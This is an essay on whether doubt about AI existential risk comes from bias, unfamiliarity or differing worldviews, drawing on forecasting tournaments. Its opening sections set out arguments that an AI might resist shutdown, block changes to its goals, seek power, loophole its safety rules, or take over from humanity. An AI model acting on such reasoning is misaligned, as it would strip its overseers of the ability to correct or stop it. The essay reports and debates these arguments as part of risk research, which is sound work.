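# Does doubt about AI catastrophe come from bias or unfamiliarity? The empirical tests

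## The charge that skeptics are biased or uninformed, and what it predicts

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could well cause one this century, while others of equal standing think the chance is close to zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) illustrates the extremes with two computer scientists: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Here, skeptics are people who give AI-caused existential catastrophe a low probability (under 1% by 2100 in the main studies), and the concerned are people who give it a substantial one, usually above 10%. Many skeptics still call the risk serious, because even a 0.5% chance is a lot when everyone could die.

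People who worry about AI catastrophe often say that skeptics either haven't read the case for danger or dismiss it because of money, pride or temperament, rather than on the merits of the arguments. Researchers have begun to collect evidence on whether this is true.

### The case for danger and where skeptics part from it

The core of the case for concern about AI, as Yoshua Bengio puts it in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), is that companies are racing to build systems smarter than people and nobody yet knows how to make such a system behave as its developers intend.

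The usual explanation for why a misbehaving system would be dangerous and not just useless is instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), pairs this idea with another, which he called orthogonality. Orthogonality means that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Instrumental convergence means that certain intermediate aims help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent can usually do more for a future goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. It has similar reasons to stop anyone from changing its goals and to gather resources and control. Bengio concludes that controlling people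 or getting rid of them is a plausible strategy for a system determined to stay switched on.

Getting from there to catastrophe takes a chain of further claims. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote out a much-discussed version, which David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates as six claims about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act on goals.
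2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems with the goals people want will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the systems with wrong goals will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each of his six claims conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each claim 80% ends up with a 26% probability of catastrophe, while someone who gives each 40% ends up with 0.4%. Those two people are on opposite sides of this debate, yet both can have understood the argument fully.

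Skeptics reject different steps in the argument for AI catastrophe. Bengio has heard some argue that human-level AI is impossible or centuries away, and others that superhuman systems will be kind to us or that companies will only build safe ones. Thorstad disputes instrumental convergence itself. He argues that even if power would help with most goals, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it. The case for catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that a wide range of agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

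Some people worried about AI catastrophe have tried to close this gap with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain kind of model, most ways of assigning rewards favor keeping options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state permanently, or enter a room with two states and stay in either. If three different rewards are assigned to the three states at random, the best one is in the room two times out of three, and a patient agent will then avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that designers could replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. By the same theorem, most agents would now go there and stay, so the danger would be easy to fix. If a clever agent would instead see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then the number of states was never a good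 guide to its behavior. He adds that we can learn little about which reward assignments training will produce by counting the possible ones.

Christian Tarsney takes a middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He finds an element of truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the claim may predict little, because ranking an agent's options by how much power they give sometimes requires knowing its final goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which is the case that people worried about AI catastrophe have in mind.

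Thorstad and Bengio are both informed, yet they disagree about how advanced systems will handle instructions. Thorstad doubts that such systems will take instructions in a disastrously literal way. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that a model can identify what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when its task and its rules conflict, which is what worries Bengio. If a system has a goal and a written safety rule that are hard to satisfy together, its search for a solution is likely to turn up a reading of the rule that fits the wording but defeats the purpose, much as a corporate legal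 team finds loopholes.

### The charge against skeptics

A debunking charge is the claim that a belief deserves less trust because of how people came to hold it, whatever the arguments for it. Yampolskiy (2021) makes the fullest such charge against skeptics in *AI Risk Skepticism*, where he sorts them by the source of their doubt. He says some have no relevant training and others have the wrong training. Being an AI researcher does not make someone an expert on AI safety, he writes, just as being an expert on cement does not mean knowing where the emergency exits should go. Many commentators strike him as completely unaware of the literature, and he says some have encountered only weak versions of the argument for AI risk and rebutted those.

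He also argues that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe, and he compares them to the tobacco and oil companies that denied the harm they did. He adds optimism bias (thinking oneself less exposed to bad outcomes than one is) and confirmation bias (interpreting new information to fit what one already believes). He cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that the prospect of a machine that outperforms humans threatens people's sense of their own worth, so they reject the idea even if it is true.

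Yampolskiy also writes that an intelligent person who reads the strongest work on AI risk will find it hard to doubt its scientific merit, so education seems to him the only way to make denial less common. This prediction is hard to reconcile with what he says about motive. Reading the literature should persuade skeptics if they are uninformed, but not if their salaries are the main obstacle to understanding it. The paper does not separate these two explanations, which call for different remedies and predict different experimental results.

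In their survey *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) classify skeptical positions "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes from the start that the thinking is mistaken. They attribute the lack of urgency about AI risk to a lack of education. In the introduction, they promise to reveal critics' motivations implicitly, but they later say that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any skeptic has a hidden agenda, and they invite readers to ask the question of both sides. The later statement is sounder, because a catalogue of published arguments contains no evidence about why the people who made them believe them.

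Bengio's essay is milder. He mostly addresses objections on their merits and makes the charge in asides. He says many "no worry" arguments are just "intuitions of people who feel certain that there is no danger", without a convincing chain of reasoning behind them. He also says that arguments for speeding AI up often come from very rich individuals and corporate lobbies with a financial interest, and that developers facing an uncertain risk can easily persuade themselves that they will find a solution in time. With stakes this high, he argues, one should have very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. A skeptic could accept that standard and still put the probability of catastrophe at half a percent, because the standard concerns how to act under uncertainty.

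Bengio's own history complicates the charge that skeptics are simply uninformed. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says that he had read several books on AI safety and knew some of the arguments, but did not take them seriously until he thought about what the future might hold for his children and grandchild. He had also just seen from ChatGPT that the field was moving faster than he and his colleagues had expected. People worried about AI catastrophe can read his change of mind as overcoming a bias, while skeptics can argue that he was persuaded by emotion rather than by the arguments.

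More recent versions of the charge rest on data. Field, who surveyed 111 AI experts, reports that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar complaint about a forecasting tournament in which skeptics discussed the risk for months and hardly changed their views. He writes that many participants had never really encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was probably too little. He may be right, but he doesn't say how much discussion would have been enough, so no result could refute the complaint. The scientist Michael Nielsen writes in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that he set aside a few weeks to decide what he thought about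 the question, found it much harder than expected, and spent several months on it. Anyone who wants to test whether exposure changes minds has to say beforehand how much exposure counts.

### The charge in reverse

Skeptics make a similar charge against people who worry about AI catastrophe. They say the concerned talk mostly to people who agree with them, and that the idea appeals to a certain kind of clever person whether or not it is true. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, is the best-known version. Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine strangers in robes who come to the door with an airtight case that a UFO will arrive in two years. Taking the inside view means weighing their arguments. Taking the outside view means noticing the robes, the remote compound and the speaking in unison, and concluding that this is a cult. He thinks the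 movement around AI risk fails the outside test, and that its members' intelligence makes matters worse, because very smart people can win arguments without being right. He keeps this criticism separate from his objections to the argument itself, such as his doubt that a highly complex mind would have a simple goal.

Testimony from the concerned side gives the story some support. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried forecasters in the tournament, who wrote afterwards that he was unprepared to argue with smart people who thought recent AI progress was hype. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, an online forum where concern about AI is common, that he had mostly forgotten they existed. This is one man's recollection, but it is more believable because it runs against his own interest.

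The same slant could arise without social pressure, through a selection effect, which is a pattern produced by who enters or stays in a group rather than by the cause under study. People who find the case for danger gripping may make a career of it, but those who find it absurd on first hearing have little reason to spend ten years writing against it. Over time, most of the polished arguments and recognized experts will be on the side that sees danger, whether or not that side is right. Yampolskiy acknowledges his own bias in his closing lines, since as a safety researcher he would gain if the field flourished. He suggests that juries of scientists from outside the field might weigh the evidence.

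### Why debunking is not rebuttal

A rebuttal gives a reason to think that a claim is false or that an argument for it fails, while a debunking charge gives a reason to discount the person who makes the claim. Yampolskiy's paper contains many of both. For example, when skeptics say that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, he replies that computer viruses are already a crude form of malicious AI and that "just turn it off" is no practical answer to them. This is a rebuttal, because whether it is right doesn't depend on anyone's financial interests.

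*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, holds that a useful argument is more likely to succeed when its conclusion is true than when it is false. It gives the example of two clowns, one who says that 2+2=4 and one who says that 2+2=5. "You are a clown" works equally well against both, while "What you said implies that 0=1" works only against the clown who is wrong. MIRI wrote this to defend people worried about AI from comparisons with a cult, but the principle applies equally to attacks on skeptics, since it is easy to point out that an AI executive owns stock whether AI is dangerous or harmless.

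Debunking can still show that an opinion is poor evidence. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may happen to be right, but its reading is no reason to think the room is at 20 degrees. Likewise, if skeptics' low estimates came from their salaries, outsiders should stop counting those estimates as expert evidence. They would then have less evidence of safety, but no new evidence of danger. MIRI allows that surface signs about a speaker are useful up to a point, but holds that they lose most of their value once one has heard the arguments. Most people will never work through the arguments in detail, however, so for them it matters a good deal why the experts disagree.

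### Three hypotheses and what each predicts

This literature offers three explanations of skepticism, often in the same paragraph. The unfamiliarity hypothesis is that skeptics doubt the risk because they have not met or understood the main arguments. The bias hypothesis is that they know the arguments but reject them because of motives or habits of thought that do not reliably lead to true beliefs. The worldview hypothesis is that the two sides understand each other but start from different assumptions about how fast the world changes, what counts as evidence, and how far to trust a long chain of reasoning. The experts in Field's survey may illustrate such a difference, since they fell into two clusters, one that regards AI as a controllable tool and another that regards it as an uncontrollable agent. The tool cluster was also less familiar with safety research, so more than one explanation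 can apply to the same group, or even the same person.

They do come apart in what they lead one to expect.

| Test | Unfamiliarity | Bias | Worldview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics hear the arguments at length | Their estimates rise markedly | Little movement, however good the arguments | Little movement, except where new facts bear on a shared assumption |
| Skeptics restate the arguments | Poor at first, better after study | Competent, perhaps distorted at the most unwelcome steps | Accurate enough for the concerned to accept |
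| Researchers compare knowledge with concern | Concern rises with knowledge, even among people who did not choose the subject out of worry | Concern follows income, employer or identity more than knowledge | Concern follows general views about change and evidence more than knowledge |
| Researchers score forecasts | Skeptics do worse on AI questions until they have studied the subject | Informed skeptics keep erring in the direction that suits them | Similar scores where the past is a good guide, a gap where the sides expect different rates of change |

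How much a result should count depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a neighbor's car is missing from her drive at eleven on a weekday morning. If she is at work, the car is gone nine times in ten. If she is at home ill, it is gone one time in ten, because her son has borrowed it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9 in favor of work. Someone who had thought work and illness equally likely should now be 90% confident that she is at work. Someone who had heard her coughing all night, and thought illness nine times as likely as work, should now think the two equally likely. If she leaves her curtains drawn on working days and sick days alike, drawn curtains have a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change either person's estimate.

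If skeptics spend two months on the arguments and hardly change their minds, that is evidence against the unfamiliarity hypothesis, and the evidence is stronger the longer and better the exposure was. But it barely helps distinguish bias from a difference in worldview, since we would expect the same result from either. Comparing people's knowledge with their concern has a different weakness. Worried people read about AI risk, so knowledge and concern would rise together even if reading never changed anyone's mind.

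Scoring forecasts seems to be the cleanest test, so the main studies recruited superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Most have no career in AI to protect, so the conflict of interest that Yampolskiy describes hardly applies to them. But they may well be unfamiliar with the subject, and neither they nor anyone else has a track record on forecasts for 2100.

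No one can score a forecast about 2100 today. One substitute is intersubjective accuracy, which is how well a forecaster predicts other people's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten describes reciprocal scoring, a payment scheme based on this measure that rewards participants for correctly guessing what others will guess. If a group's median estimate is 2%, a participant who predicted a median of 3% does better than one who predicted 20%. This measure is useful in the dispute over skeptics because someone who doesn't understand how the other side thinks will usually be bad at guessing its forecasts. But it measures knowledge of opinion, so if a whole group shares a mistake, the forecaster who predicts that mistake scores highest.

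## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity on an online platform and try to change each other's minds. The economist Ezra Karger runs the institute with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments identified the first superforecasters. The tournament allows a before-and-after comparison of skeptics' views, because people with low estimates of AI risk recorded their estimates, spent months in contact with people whose estimates were higher, and could then revise.

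### Who took part and what they did

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the institute's web pages swap the two figures. One of these is the post by Rose Hadshar and the institute on the AI results, but its tables show 88 superforecasters.

The organizers recruited experts by writing to AI labs, university departments and think tanks, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. More than 500 people applied. Two analysts judged their expertise from publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The final group had 32 experts on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological threats, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate.

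Karger calls the participants a convenience sample in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament may also have missed people at both extremes. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong, and he suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to take part.

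It had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts, and they revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organizers merged these into mixed teams, which discussed the questions again.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of the other teams and made final revisions.

The two groups therefore had no direct contact until the third stage. Everyone had to answer the questions about existential risks, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions on topics such as AI spending. At every stage, participants wrote explanations of their forecasts, totaling more than five million words by Karger's count.

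Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. For questions with answers due by 2024 or 2030, the organizers set aside money for later bonuses, using a scoring rule under which forecasters expect to earn most by stating their true beliefs. That doesn't work for 2100, so on the long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which paid participants for accurately predicting the forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts. Participants also gave their own estimates of the long-range risks without being paid for accuracy, and the headline results are mostly these estimates.

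### The forecasts for AI

The organizers asked about two outcomes, a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years and an extinction in which AI reduces the human population below 5,000. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

By the 1% standard, the median superforecaster is a skeptic. The median AI expert's estimate of 3% is too high for a skeptic but well below the 10% or more typical of people who are concerned. The tournament grouped participants by profession rather than by their views on AI risk, and some superforecasters were more worried than most of the experts.

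Neither outcome covers everything that people worried about AI have in mind. If AI systems took permanent control and left most people alive, Carlsmith would count that as an existential catastrophe, but it would be neither a catastrophe nor an extinction under the tournament's definitions. Many of the arguments for low extinction estimates were about how hard it is to kill everyone, and someone could accept them and still expect AI to take over. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara. Another argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote tribes in Papua New Guinea than people have to exterminate raccoons.

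The two groups were much closer on how fast AI would advance. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038 and 2050 respectively. After the tournament, the organizers asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labor, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so the experts' median was still six times as high under the same assumption.

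The experts and superforecasters disagreed sharply about what advanced AI would do to the economy. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thinks this helps explain why they disagree about risk. The experts expect new capabilities to transform the world quickly, while the superforecasters expect people to absorb them gradually, with regulation along the way. The worldview hypothesis predicts this kind of difference.

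According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. If skeptics doubted AI risk only because they hadn't read about AI, we wouldn't expect them to be less worried about nuclear weapons too. A general belief about how fragile the world is would explain the pattern better, but so would a cheerful or gloomy temperament, which is a bias. Karger says he can't distinguish between these explanations. He adds that someone might expect AI to make biological or nuclear disasters more likely, which would also make the estimates rise together. The experts weren't gloomy about every risk, since they and the superforecasters gave nearly the same probability, about 0.004%, to extinction from asteroids and other natural causes.

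The superforecasters also thought AI risk deserved attention. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they divided a hypothetical $50 billion in the survey after the tournament.

### How far the estimates moved

In the first stage, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap more than halved, from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the ratio between the two medians fell only from 12 to about 8.

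If unfamiliarity were the main problem, the superforecasters should have raised their estimates of the risk. Instead, their median fell slightly, and the experts' estimates came down. Taken at face value, this is evidence against unfamiliarity as the main source of skepticism, and against the view that the case for danger persuades most people who hear it from an informed advocate.

The fall in the experts' estimates calls for some caution. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, and a median can fall without anyone changing their mind if the people with the highest estimates leave. Karger thinks those who left wouldn't have revised much anyway, but he also calls the dropout a big problem for measuring changes of belief. The fall is statistically significant only if each forecast is treated as independent, which is doubtful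 for people who spent months talking to each other. Karger also mentions news during those months, such as growing attention to AI safety, as a possible cause. None of this explains why the superforecasters didn't raise their estimates, since few of them dropped out and they had access to the same news.

Karger read many of the exchanges as they happened and found the quality very uneven. Some were excellent, with people admitting they had overlooked a fact and revising a forecast. Others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one type of exchange, an expert would base a forecast on *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century. A superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. They got no further because they disagreed about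 whether a careful thinker's judgment should count when there is no track record to check it against.

The numbers may also be less reliable than they look. In a separate survey, several hundred members of the public gave a median of 2% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. The organizers then showed them the known probabilities of eight or ten rare events and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million. When the organizers removed the rarest examples, they found that some people had just been choosing the lowest probability on offer. Nobody has run this test on the experts or the superforecasters. Superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, so some of the gap between 3% and 0.38% could come from how the two groups express "very unlikely" in numbers.

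### The authors' explanation: a search for confirming evidence

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesians, who adjust a probability by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. They find it less puzzling if participants had limited rationality and looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. They suggest that people would do this more freely on questions where nobody will be able to embarrass them with the right answer. This is almost certainly the case for forecasts about 2100, whereas a forecast about 2024 could be proved wrong within two years.

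This is a version of the bias hypothesis that applies to both sides, though the two findings the authors cite for it are both about the concerned group. The strongest proponents of AI risk gave especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

Extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence for bias, because an unbiased person who expected danger from AI later this century would make them too. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous around 2050 has no reason to disagree with a skeptic about what will happen by 2024. Karger makes much the same point to Rodriguez and Harris. He compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found little difference in their short-range forecasts. His explanation is that a flat line and an exponential curve look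 alike near the start, so the two sides may expect very different futures and still agree about the next few years.

In percentage points, the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts of AI-caused extinction grows for later dates, as the authors' account suggests, but as a ratio it is largest for the nearest date. For 2030, the experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, a ratio of 200. The ratio was about 37 for 2050 and about 8 for 2100. These medians are for whole groups, not for the strongest proponents whom the article describes, and probabilities this small are unreliable. Still, the choice between percentage points and ratios affects which forecasts look extreme.

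People who thought the risk was high overestimated how many of their peers agreed with them. This is better evidence, since it is a plain error. It fits McCluskey's recollection of his time on LessWrong and supports the skeptics' claim that the concerned live in a bubble. But someone can misjudge how many people share a view without having reached that view for bad reasons. It would help to know whether strong skeptics underestimated how many of their peers thought the risk was high. If they did, both errors most likely come from the common habit of assuming that others think as we do, which isn't specific to the concerned.

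The lack of convergence isn't necessarily irrational either. Suppose one person starts at 0.5% and another at 6%, and both learn something that is twice as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the first should move to about 1% and the second to about 11%. Both have updated correctly, and their estimates still differ by a factor of 11. Bayesians who share their starting assumptions will converge as they pool what they know, but the worldview hypothesis is that these two groups don't share them.

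The authors' diagnosis fits the results, but the worldview hypothesis fits most of them about as well. It would help to know how participants treated individual arguments, for example whether they accepted a weak argument for their own side and rejected an equally weak one for the other.

### Do better predictors of opinion know more about risk?

The forecasters who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The difference was large for AI, as Hadshar's figures show.

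| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 (median) | AI extinction by 2100 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| All AI experts (29 or 30 people) | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts in the top fifth at predicting others (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |
| All superforecasters (88 people) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth at predicting others (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |

Skeptics could take this as a sign that the better forecasters agree with them. Some evidence supports using the measure this way. Karger and his colleagues split 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them short-range questions. They paid one group for accuracy and another for predicting what superforecasters would say, and gave the third no reward for accuracy. The two rewarded groups did about equally well, and both beat the third. Hadshar also cites evidence that people who predict others' answers well tend to be more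 accurate on short-range questions. Nobody knows whether that holds for forecasts out to 2100.

The link between good scores and low estimates could also arise without any difference in judgment about AI. If people guess others' answers by assuming that everyone thinks roughly as they do, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.05% will miss the superforecasters' median by a third of a percentage point and the experts' by three points. Someone at 20% will miss them by about 20 and 17 points. If errors are measured in percentage points, the skeptic scores far better without knowing more about AI or other people. If they are measured as ratios, the two do about equally well. One therefore can't infer much from the link without knowing how much of it comes from the arithmetic.

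The superforecasters may also have outscored the experts simply because they knew their colleagues. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts, but superforecasters were better at predicting those of other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another. This can't explain why better predictors tended to give lower estimates within each group, though the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people.

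The superforecasters predicted the experts' answers about as well as the experts themselves did, which bears directly on the charge that skeptics are uninformed. They evidently knew roughly how worried the experts were, but this doesn't show that they understood why.

### Was the exchange too thin?

Scott Alexander's complaint about too little exposure is the most serious challenge to reading the tournament as a test of unfamiliarity. He extends it to the AI experts, suggesting in Astral Codex Ten that some of them might have been people who make robot arms. He still calls the result a real, strong disagreement, and doesn't think bad incentives or stupid forecasters explain it. The result led him to lower his own estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%, and he says McCluskey's account of the skeptics' arguments was the main thing that kept him from deferring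 further.

McCluskey took part as a superforecaster and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met. He didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, like earlier hype that had ended in disappointment, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it very mysterious how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and the problem began to look solvable. He suspected the same person had other doubts of this kind that never came up.

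That anecdote is the tournament's best evidence for unfamiliarity, because specific knowledge removed a specific doubt. But McCluskey met only a small fraction of the 169 participants, and the institute says its experts included well-published AI researchers from leading labs. A skeptical participant made the opposite complaint, that most of the worried people he met understood machine learning only superficially and hadn't engaged with the best criticisms of their view. Doubts about whether AI progress was real also can't explain most of the gap, because the median superforecaster expected advanced AI by 2060.

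Participants agree more that the discussion was thin. McCluskey counted 59 questions and would have preferred to spend the time on a few cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Karger puts the whole commitment at about 50 hours, or some 50 minutes per question if spread evenly. One participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics. The same person often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Participant Damien Laird also reported that discussion faded as the tournament went on. This weakened the test most in its later stages, because superforecasters and experts met only then, when many people were tired or had left.

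The teams' written summaries show more directly whether the main arguments came up, and the evidence is mixed. One team's summary includes its AI expert's argument that a system trying to maximize its reward would have to prevent humans from shutting it down. This is an instrumental convergence argument, though the summary doesn't use the term. Other teams discussed self-improving AI, and AI systems that destroy humanity as a side effect of some other project. Yet one team wrote that AIs were unlikely to have "ill intent" and asked what incentive they would have to act against people. The standard case for danger doesn't require ill intent, and it includes a well-known answer to the question about incentives. At least some participants had either not heard that answer or not found it worth discussing.

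The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few minds changed even among the most active participants, who should have moved most if thin engagement were the only reason people kept their views. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because being active in a tournament about every kind of disaster isn't the same as studying AI. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute went back to a few of the forecasters, and most of them didn't want to change their answers.

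Two outside evaluators commissioned by the Unjournal (2024) raised other problems with the institute's original report. *Deep Analysis*, a comparison of the report and the journal article written for the Unjournal by the AI model Claude, lists their main points. They criticized the statistical methods and the lack of training for participants, and asked whether the analysis had allowed for bias from dropouts. They also asked whether showing people earlier published forecasts had anchored their answers. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that it had, because others didn't want to exceed Ord's estimate of roughly 10%. But the same estimate could only have raised the answer of a superforecaster inclined to say 0.1%.

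In a passage of the article quoted by *Deep Analysis*, Karger and his colleagues concede that it may have been a mistake not to keep participants anonymous throughout, because people change their minds more easily in private and when they haven't publicly committed to a view. Karger would also ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. But he points out that critics can say of any study that people should have engaged for longer, and he thinks these participants engaged more deeply than those in any earlier study of the subject. The institute ran a follow-up in 2023, dealing only with AI, to test whether the disagreement would persist after closer contact.

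## The 2023 collaboration between skeptics and the concerned

The follow-up, held in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree restate each other's views and agree on what evidence would change their views. Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants discussed only AI for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues write in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that they designed the project partly to check the complaints about the tournament. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on it in December 2025.

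This collaboration is the most direct test so far of the unfamiliarity hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, two months of reading and debate with well-chosen opponents should have raised the skeptics' estimates markedly.

### Eight weeks of paid argument

The institute recruited the skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, from its own tournament. All had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, and they had impressed the organizers or other participants with their explanations and willingness to work with others.

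To recruit the concerned side, the institute began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. It then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. It wanted people who could clearly explain the case for danger and would probably put the risk above 10%. Several of the people it recruited had good public records as short-range forecasters.

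The skeptics read *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why AI could make this century the most important in history, and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

Most of the debate happened on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long.

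The institute asked for three to ten hours of work a week and paid by the hour for up to ten. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most anyone could be paid for, and the median concerned participant worked 31. The extra reading and question sessions account for part of the difference, but the skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations. They were also more likely to meet deadlines. A refusal to spend time on the subject therefore doesn't explain why these skeptics weren't more worried.

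The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute counted human extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and, for at least a million years, kept the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. This definition is somewhat broader than the tournament's definition of extinction, but both exclude an AI takeover that most people survive.

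### Why the estimates changed

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| People who raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
| People who lowered it | 4 | 6 |
| People who left it alone | 1 | 5 |

The eleventh skeptic's estimate also rose, but only because the first one contained a typing error.

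Each group had eleven people, so its median was one person's answer. In the concerned group, that was the same person at the start and the end, who lowered their estimate from 25% to 20% because people in a position to act had taken the risk more seriously than expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were beginning to respond. The fall in the concerned median, the largest change in the headline results, was therefore due to the news rather than the skeptics' arguments.

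Two more of the six who lowered their estimates gave similar reasons. One halved an estimate of 60%, partly because the change in public mood made governments or companies more likely to slow AI research. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation. A fourth had been reasoning from the fate of the other human species that died out after *Homo sapiens* appeared, and found evidence that this record was less bleak than it had seemed. A fifth went from 65% to 55% by giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without wiping people out soon afterwards, which is not a much more optimistic view. The sixth gave no reason.

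The skeptics' reasons had more to do with the arguments. One nearly tripled an estimate of 0.4% after considering that conflict might be likely in a period when AI systems have growing control over people but are not yet clearly superior. Another doubled an estimate of 0.1% after noticing that a collapse this century with extinction later would count, and after learning how worried some of the technology's developers were. The skeptic whose final estimate was the median conceded that AI might prove so useful that people would rely on it where it could do harm.

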